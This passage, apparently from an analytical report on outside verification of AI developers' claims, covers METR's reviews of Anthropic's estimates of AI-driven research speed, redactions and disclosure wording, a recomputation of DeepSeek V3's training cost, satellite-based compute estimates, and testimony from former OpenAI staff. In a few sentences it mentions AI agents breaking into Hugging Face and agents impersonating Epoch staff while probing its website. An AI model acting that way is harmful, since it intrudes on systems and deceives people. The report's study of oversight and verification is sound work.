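The survey's wording could have influenced people's answers. Anthropic told them at the top that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher danger level. The table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this phrase might lead people to understate what the model could do.

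METR had a more general doubt about asking staff, because its own randomised trials on software developers had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time using a model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools.

Finally, the survey covered only part of the danger. Models could run every experiment and analyse every result while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress might then be far faster even though no researcher had been fully replaced. METR therefore thought that ruling out full automation did not rule out the risk.

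### Why METR accepted the rating

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research independently, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it, and its scores on the capabilities index. METR found this material helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original risk report alone.

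Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of uneventful public use can confirm a rating, but only after the company has decided to release the model. They also provide no evidence about a model used only inside the company, where automated research would start. METR noted that neither the risk report nor its own review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6.

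On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one of the report as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. In the second version METR dropped its complaint about the missing answer, along with a complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. The second version therefore contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the first contains a significant one. METR advises people to read the first version.

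### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Before its next risk report, Anthropic changed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the new version in the company's July 2026 safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential material.

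The new threshold covers the danger of AI speeding up research without replacing anyone, which METR had complained was missing. But the February and August conclusions now address different questions, so comparing them would not show whether the risk has grown.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a public version and a longer private one, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what METR disclosed about the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

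METR recalculated one of Anthropic's leading indicators using figures from the private version and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, since those are also "not yet" 2.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any realistic margin of error. If the errors are symmetrical with a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 44% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not to a level most people would describe as "not yet". Anthropic's sentence accurately reported which side of 2 the estimate fell on, but omitted how close to 2 it was and how uncertain it was.

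METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risks become high.

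In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" and disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to ship. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also admitted that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons requests had not covered the platforms where outside workers rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left this out, so the understatement about research speed is better evidence of flattering wording on one point than of a policy of hiding bad news.

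METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing from this review or the February one. METR had seen much less confidential data for these reviews than for its work on research speed, so Anthropic may have removed nothing only because there was little to remove.

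### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For that work, METR staff had access to Anthropic's data and researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

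Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores instead of running its own tests. It could question the people who had produced those scores, which outsiders cannot do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. METR divided the index's yearly rise since October 2025 by its yearly rise in the earlier period.

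| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. The scale matters a great deal because ability has no natural unit. If a company's models score 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, yearly progress has doubled from 10 points to 20. On a logarithmic scale, however, the two steps are equal, so progress hasn't sped up. METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches or compresses the scale in a similar way. Most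 of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether 1.1 or 2.9 is nearer the truth.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 with other developers' models included. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If 1.4 is the better estimate, Anthropic was well short of doubling its pace.

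The choice of starting period also affects the ratio, much as the choice of base year affected Soviet growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader's reworking of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 index points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic and its normal pace was 20 points a year, the speed-up would be only 1.45. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The policy guards against this by using the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, but someone still has to decide which period counts as sustained.

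METR also gave reasons the true figure could be higher, such as research being closer to full automation than it appeared. It warned that Anthropic's models were approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, and that gains on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to less well-defined work.

### The pace visible from outside

The released models' scores alone would probably have led to a smaller estimate of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that those scores could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. As Anthropic finished more of them, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7, in an earlier system card for one of its Haiku models, to METR's 1.9.

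Later models can show whether a company's progress has sped up or it has had a one-off gain. A hypothetical company's index used to rise by 15 points a year. Six months after a suspected change, the company releases a model that scores 15 points higher than the last one. Either progress has doubled to 30 points a year, or the company made its usual 7.5 points of progress and had a one-off gain of another 7.5. Both explanations fit the released model. For a model finished six months later, the total gain would be 30 points under the first explanation and 22.5 under the second. If the company keeps that model private, only its staff can tell which explanation is right.

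A model that Anthropic never released has no launch date. METR helped solve this problem by dating each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

Delays before release can hide a speed-up even if the company eventually releases every model. A constant delay doesn't distort an outsider's estimate of the pace, just as constant padding didn't distort estimates of Soviet growth. But if the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the models released in that year represent only nine months of progress. A company that had doubled its pace would then appear to have increased it by only 50%.

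The unreleased models don't fully settle the matter. METR's evidence rules out a jump at Mythos with no later acceleration, but in dprkay's reworking, a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits METR's data well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Outsiders who can't see unreleased models may therefore sometimes be missing less than they would expect.

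*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist opened in 2024, raises a sharper objection about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. Responding to METR's report, the blogger pointed out that the change in Anthropic's pace is visible in Epoch's public index. OpenAI's models had also roughly doubled their pace in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, so their speed-up in late 2025 might reflect the same improvement in training methods, a year later.

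This objection is consistent with the estimate of 1.9. If it is right, Anthropic doubled its pace without AI doing much of the work, and so did not meet the second half of the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR partly agrees with that objection and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

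If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. On a strict reading, AI would not have caused a doubling. But in Cotra's summary, the policy requires only that overall progress doubles and that AI is a plausible explanation, so 80% would be enough.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much AI had helped. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. The average was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

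People in other surveys gave much lower figures. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had tripled the speed of their work but multiplied its value by only 1.4 to 2. METR expected answers about speed to be higher, because saving time on a task that matters little adds little value. Anthropic's staff had better models, but they were also answering questions about speed, which tend to produce higher figures.

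A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company may nonetheless be consistent. Cotra's argument is that researchers control only part of the process. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If better algorithms used to supply a share *s* of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then speeding up overall progress by a factor *A* requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

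1 + (*A* − 1) ÷ *s*.

With *A* = 2 and *s* = ½, this is 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of researchers' effective time, so a threefold gain requires nine times as much time. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly 10, close to the 12 in the polls.

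This resembles Khanin's practice of checking one rough method against another, but here the check is too loose to confirm much. Under the same formula, researchers would need to be only about 3 times as fast if METR's figure is 1.4, but 23 times as fast if it is 2.9, so a poll result of 5 or 20 would also have seemed to agree with part of METR's range.

METR (2026) had already run into the same problem in July 2026, when it used Anthropic's statement that its code output had risen eightfold to estimate how much more productive the company's researchers had become. Two kinds of explanation fit the figure. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the time they saved on other work because extra code was of little use without that work. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, with researchers choosing to write more code because it was so valuable.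 An analyst therefore can't work out the productivity gain from the eightfold figure without knowing how useful the extra code was.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and state which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing, so readers can't judge whether they answer nostalgebraist's objection.

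Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the decision in a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and confirmed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that outsiders would have more trouble verifying METR's findings, but said the removed details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

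This defence is convincing for redacting a description of a new training method, but less so for redacting the overall direction of the evidence. Anthropic could have let METR publish how many of the redacted measures pointed to a speed-up above 2 and how many pointed to one below 2. That would have given a competitor very little help.

The defence applies equally to evidence that AI is speeding up research a lot and evidence that it isn't, so the redactions alone don't show which conclusion the hidden material supports. METR's conclusions offer a faint clue. The published analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 and include a 1.4, but METR settled on about 2 and treated 1.3 as the low end of what would not surprise it, so the unpublished evidence evidently didn't lower its estimate. That evidence wasn't conclusive, though. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its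 own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, as outside economists did with the CIA's 1976 revision of Soviet defence spending. METR is further removed from the result than the CIA was, and it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising redactions.

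METR disclosed two other problems. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Also, one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### What Anthropic told investors

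Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so it has a reason not to play down a risk it knows about. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two amendments that Anthropic made to the prospectus in November. The table lists them with the other statements on research speed.

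| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | The central estimate is just below 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Prospectus, first amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Models are improving about twice as fast as before |
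| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Prospectus, second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic's public position on the threshold went from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, but the underlying estimates hardly changed. METR's recalculation from the August records gave 1.97 and its November analysis gave 1.9, though the two came from different indicators. Much of the change was in what Anthropic chose to disclose and how it applied the threshold, but someone who followed only the public statements would have thought that research had sped up sharply in the autumn.

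Zinner points out that the last two rows can both be true, although they appear to conflict. The system card covers a single model. In the second amendment, Anthropic explained that it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

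Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold without conceding that it had already met it in July, which METR thought plausible. Outsiders can't check a decision that rests on expectations about models that don't exist yet. The forecasts behind the decision are probably similar to those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

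## Checking DeepSeek's training cost against its hardware

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, but they can check some claims about how a company trained a model, because training uses a certain number of chips for a certain time. In December 2024 DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. That figure has held up, although many people took it to mean something DeepSeek hadn't claimed.

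### Recomputing the bill

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek listed the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage of training and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
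| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The multiplication is correct, and the price is reasonable. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour for similar work, which would put V3's training cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

To check the hours, an analyst needs to know how much arithmetic the training required. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Training therefore takes about

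6 × *N* × *D* operations,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the H800's peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. Chips never reach their peak in real training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The table compares V3 with other training runs.

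| Training run | Share of 16-bit peak speed |
|---|---|
| V3, from the calculation above | 35% |
| V3, as DeepSeek later measured it | 39–44% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) | 38–43% |
| Beam, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | 18–21% |

DeepSeek's measurement is higher partly because it counts some operations that the rule leaves out. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak speed and lowers the share of that peak used in training V3 to 17%. Epoch AI got 23% in its own check because it assumed a slower version of the H800. Epoch AI found the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design.

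At the table's efficiencies of 18% to 44%, pre-training would have taken 2.1 to 5.1 million chip-hours and cost $4 million to $10 million. Even with the chips running at their full 8-bit peak, it would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so a reported total of 400,000 would have been physically impossible.

This check only tests whether the reported hours fit the other published numbers. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters, but they can't count the tokens in its training data. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, the result would still be 35%. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek reported that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, the run would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original figure, though both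 figures come from DeepSeek.

The rule roughly predicts the difference in chip-hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B if Meta and DeepSeek used similar amounts of text, although some sceptics thought V3 was too good for its budget. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama performed no better than V3 after 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3 used. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for every token, because it uses all 405 billion.

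### What the $5.6 million left out

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the claim that DeepSeek had built its latest model in two months for under $6 million, roughly 3% to 5% of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on its next model. TechSpot reported that Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day because investors believed DeepSeek had needed so little hardware.

DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Since the figure was a rental cost for chips, it also excluded salaries and hardware purchases. It also left out the extra training for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 and that had caused the excitement. Epoch AI estimated that this training cost about $1 million, based on settings from DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek disclosed its narrow definition and most readers missed it, so this is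 a weaker case of misleading reporting than a lab leaving out its bad results.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's wider spending is from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, including some weaker versions, and estimated that its servers cost $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to run. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, shared these chips and used some for trading.

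Readers can't check most of this, because the detailed analysis is in a model that SemiAnalysis sells. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), which the Chinese outlet Waves published long before the dispute, gives some independent support for spending on this scale. It reports that the fund had invested about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) in two earlier clusters.

Later evidence points to fewer chips. In July 2026, minutes leaked from a meeting between DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and investors. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That implies fewer than 10,000 before then, whereas Patel and colleagues had counted 20,000 H800s and H100s alone eighteen months earlier.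 High-Flyer may have held some of the chips they counted. Liang, who was raising money, also had a reason to stress a shortage. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) described Liang's frustration at the coverage of the leaked remarks, but Bloomberg had not verified them.

Comparing $1.6 billion with $5.6 million is misleading too, because it sets the price of a company's servers against two months' rent on some of them. It is better to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of computing for all of a company's research. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, using totals from stock-market prospectuses for the two Chinese companies. If DeepSeek was similar, developing V3 used $25 million to $58 million of computing. This estimate is rough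 because it is based on three companies, but it covers all of V3's development, as most people thought the $5.6 million did.

### Estimating computing from outside

DeepSeek published its chip-hours, but many developers publish nothing comparable. Analysts can still look for the data centres those developers use. In 2025 Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centres, based mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements.

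As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert this into the electrical power available for computing. They then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. For example, if a site has 100 megawatts for computing and each chip draws 1,000 watts, multiplied by 1.74 to cover that overhead, the site can hold about 57,000 chips.

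Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which in this example means between 41,000 and 80,000 chips. At one Google building in Nebraska, its estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling almost exactly matched a permit. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. But Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the data it used to measure the errors, so the model may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

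Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Satellite images also don't show which company is renting the chips. To estimate each developer's share, Epoch combines the images with power disclosures, financial filings and other analysts' estimates. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

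| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |

The first two intervals overlap so much that either company could have been ahead. Some estimates could also change by 10 to 25% depending on whether they include the computing that partners such as Microsoft use to run a developer's models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch publishes its method, so outsiders can examine and dispute these choices. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, sells its own satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

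### A model with no published figures

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without disclosing how much computing its training used. An analyst can start from Epoch's estimate that the company has 1.19 million chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 20% of that speed, slightly better than V3 achieved, Anthropic's chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations a day. A quarter of them would have needed about 100 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, roughly 300 times V3's total. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also speculated that Mythos Preview's training used around 10²⁷ operations, based on Anthropic's overall computing supply.

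The estimate depends heavily on the guessed share of chips and length of the run. A tenth of the chips for 60 days gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and half of them for 120 days gives 2.4 × 10²⁷, ten times as much. The calculation is better at ruling out very large runs, since a run of 10²⁸ operations would have occupied every chip Anthropic had for about eight months.

Developers occasionally correct such guesses. In a note posted by Willison (2025), a writer reported being told by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Some published estimates are not based on hardware. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3 Opus's training compute from benchmark scores and labelled the result "low-precision". Because the estimate is derived from those scores, an analyst can't use it to check whether they were inflated.

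### Computing is a poor guide to capability and safety

Even an exact figure for computing would be weak evidence of how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch analyst said he believed OpenAI had found the very large GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. A count of operations doesn't measure this improvement, much as Soviet indices of physical output did not measure improvements in tractors.

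The amount of computing used to train a model is almost no guide to its safety. The same training run produced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards. A company could also remove a model's safeguards without any change visible in satellite images or a chip seller's accounts.

A physical indicator of safety would have to measure harm, and someone other than the developer would have to record it. One candidate is the number of incidents per million uses. Some of the data needed to calculate this already exists. Victims can record incidents themselves, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, could after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October agents involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,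 describes new estimates of the number of uses for ChatGPT, based on data about 8.3 million messages.

Surveys can pick up harm that nobody reports to an official body. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared data from June and September 2026 and found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched. This is mildly reassuring about AI's effect on ordinary people. But the data cover incidents with any cause, so better defences could have hidden an increase in AI-assisted attacks, and they can't show which company's models are safer.

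To calculate an incident rate for one model, analysts would need an agreed definition of an incident, a duty to report incidents, usage figures for that model, and a way to compare one chat message with an agent that works for a day. Most importantly, investigators would have to trace each incident to a model. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million uses, victims notice half of the cases, and investigators trace a fifth of those to the model. The recorded rate is then one in 10 million. If investigators learn to trace two-fifths, the recorded rate doubles even though the model is no more dangerous, just as better registration of deaths could raise the recorded Soviet infant mortality rate.

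A low rate would also be weak evidence against future disasters, since a model could be harmless in billions of ordinary conversations and still help one attacker build a weapon. The companies hold much of the missing evidence. A victim may know when an attack happened and what the intruder accessed, but if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer usually has the logs that could identify the model.

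## Former staff, victims and courts as sources on OpenAI's safety testing

Some of a developer's staff see its internal records and can talk about them after they leave. Victims keep their own records, and courts can make a company hand over documents. By late 2026 outsiders had evidence about OpenAI from all three sources, much of it hard to quantify.

### The man who oversaw the safety reports

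On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models. He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This work put him in a good position to know how OpenAI's system cards were made.

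A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks it should. Under a method it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the systems get more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

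Robinson criticised the work behind the reports more than the reports themselves. In the passages Reuters quotes, he doesn't accuse OpenAI of inventing a result or hiding a bad one. That is some evidence that he knew of no invented figures, since someone who resigns in protest has a strong reason to mention them. It is weaker evidence against selective reporting, which may look like ordinary editing to staff. Confidentiality terms could also have kept him from describing either.

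An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds models back "when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Neither statement addresses whether staff had enough time to test the 12 models. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that OpenAI doesn't ignore its tests, but not that its other launches got enough care.

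### Earlier claims that outsiders could check

Gizmodo lists several senior safety staff who had left OpenAI by July 2026. A departure alone isn't evidence about testing, and many claims by former staff are about other things. In Fortune (2024), for example, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI had shrunk to about 16. Someone could check those numbers against a staff list but wouldn't learn from it whether the remaining 16 tested models properly.

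Kokotajlo made a more useful claim in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), by Kevin Roose of The New York Times. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an unreleased version of GPT-4, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the trial had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that a small trial had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand. Kokotajlo's claim was secondhand, which is normally poor evidence, but it could be confirmed because it named a company, a country, a year and a model.

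In 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, for *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that testers who once had months now had days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It thereby accepted that the schedule was shorter and disputed only whether this mattered. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had had relatively little time. The shorter schedule is therefore well supported, but somebody would have to run a short and a long test on the same model and compare the findings to learn whether it made the results worse.

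### Weighing a witness

Testimony is most useful on matters the witness could see. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes Robinson as having led transparency work on the safety team. Josh Marshall discusses Robinson's reliability in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), noting that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist and that his team explained the technical staff's work to outsiders. Robinson is a strong witness on deadlines and on how test results became a published document, but a weaker one on whether a test measured what it was meant to.

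Specific claims deserve more attention than general ones like "the culture is broken" because somebody can prove them wrong. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatised Chinese retelling of the essay, Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or stopping a reactor from melting down. OpenAI could answer by naming staff with that experience, though Robinson might still be right about the people he had met.

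Former staff who speak out are not a random sample of a company's employees. If five of a company's 100 safety researchers resign and criticise its testing, anywhere from 5% to 100% of the group could agree with them, because those who stay mostly say nothing in public. Those who stay may be satisfied, or may think they can do more good from the inside. Robinson was advertising for a "safety transparency editor" on 10 September, less than four weeks before his essay appeared, so an outsider would have seen no sign of protest that month.

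Former staff and OpenAI both have interests at stake. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some readers wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge the criticism. It is more credible from someone who still holds shares, because they lose money if it damages the company. Someone who has sold everything can speak freely, but is also freer to exaggerate. OpenAI has customers, investors and lawsuits to consider when it replies.

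Witnesses also deserve some extra weight when their views have shifted against their earlier inclinations, as Soviet émigrés did when they praised parts of the system they had fled. By Marshall's account, Robinson joined in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting catastrophe, and came to think he could not rule out the catastrophic risks. Marshall also suggests another possible explanation, that anyone who works in a place for three years absorbs many of its assumptions.

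### Two witnesses, one rumour

Reuters, Bloomberg, TechCrunch and several other outlets reported Robinson's criticisms within a couple of days. These reports count as one source because they all drew on the same essay.

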